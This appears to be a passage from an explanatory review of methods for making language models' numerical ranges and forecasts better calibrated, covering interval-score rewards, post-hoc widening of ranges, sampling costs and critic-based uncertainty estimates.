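Newer models still have this problem. *Argo-Bench* (October 2026) tests models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on data from a simulated business. On one set of forecasts, the models' 80% ranges contained the outcome 44.7% of the time, compared with 66% for a simple no-change reference. These forecasts all come from a single simulated world, so they are not independent tests. On a harder variant of another task, the ranges were too wide instead. They contained the true value in 46 of 47 cases, although two thirds of the single-number forecasts were within 3% of it.

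Qin and Andriushchenko propose applying the interval score to logarithms as a training reward, so a miss by a factor of two gets the same penalty whether the truth is 10 or 10 million. A model still gets the best expected score by giving the range that matches its own probabilities, because taking logarithms doesn't change how much probability lies on each side of an endpoint. The method works only for positive numbers, and standard GRPO would still distort the reward.

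Limiting how many points a forecast can lose can also weaken such a score. *Argo-Bench* has this kind of limit, which designers of training rewards often use to keep extreme errors from dominating. In 3.3% of cases, the limit made it better to give a narrower range than the model's own uncertainty justified, because a bad miss could lose no more points than a moderate one.

A developer can also widen a model's ranges after training. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on estimates such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer about 60% of the time, whether the prompt asked for 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. The researchers measured how far the truth fell outside the ranges on a separate set of questions, then widened every new range enough to cover 99% of those misses. This brought coverage close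 to 99% and roughly halved the interval score.

The method needs no reinforcement learning, but it works reliably only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the adjustment. A training reward could teach a model which of its estimates are unreliable, but this method can't, because it adds the same width to every range.

### Extra samples, longer answers and users who need one number

The Distribution-Aware Reward adds almost no training time, because GRPO already makes several attempts per problem. The extra arithmetic took less than a tenth of a second in a 208-second step. However, the reward needs enough attempts to form a distribution. On the running-time task, rank correlation was 0.59 with four attempts, 0.65 with eight, and 0.66 with either 12 or 24.

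The extra computation can be much greater when the model is in use. Park and colleagues' model writes about 7 tokens per answer, so 32 attempts take about 224 tokens. When they trained it to reason before predicting solubility, each answer averaged 2,584 tokens, so 32 would take about 83,000. Reasoning also raised the error on that task from 0.73 to 1.01, so they lost no accuracy by leaving it out. On problems that require several steps of calculation, though, a model usually can't skip the reasoning.

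A model can write a range or distribution in only one attempt, with a few extra tokens. The Brier reward in *GPU Forecasters* shortened the reasoning by 982 tokens, while the CRPS reward lengthened it slightly and added 17.8 seconds to each call.

For tasks that need no reasoning, developers may not need to sample attempts. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) calculates the exact probability that a model's digit predictions assign to an interval and trains the model to increase it. A reference of 0.450 then stands for any value that rounds to 0.450, and training can also use a reference of "more than 100".

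Many users still need one number, such as a drug dose or a price. They can compute the mean, the median or another summary from the distribution, so the same trained model can serve users with different needs. On a derivation task, though, the average can be wrong even when most attempts are correct. If seven attempts give the correct answer of 100 and the eighth gives 108, the average is 101, but the most common answer is still 100.

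*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) keeps the single number and estimates its uncertainty using the critic, a second network that Proximal Policy Optimization trains to predict the reward. If the reward falls smoothly as the error grows, a low prediction from the critic means that the answer is probably far off. This gives the user a measure of how far to trust the number, without extra attempts by the model. However, the developer has to train and run the critic as well, and its prediction doesn't show whether the answer is more likely to be too high or too low.
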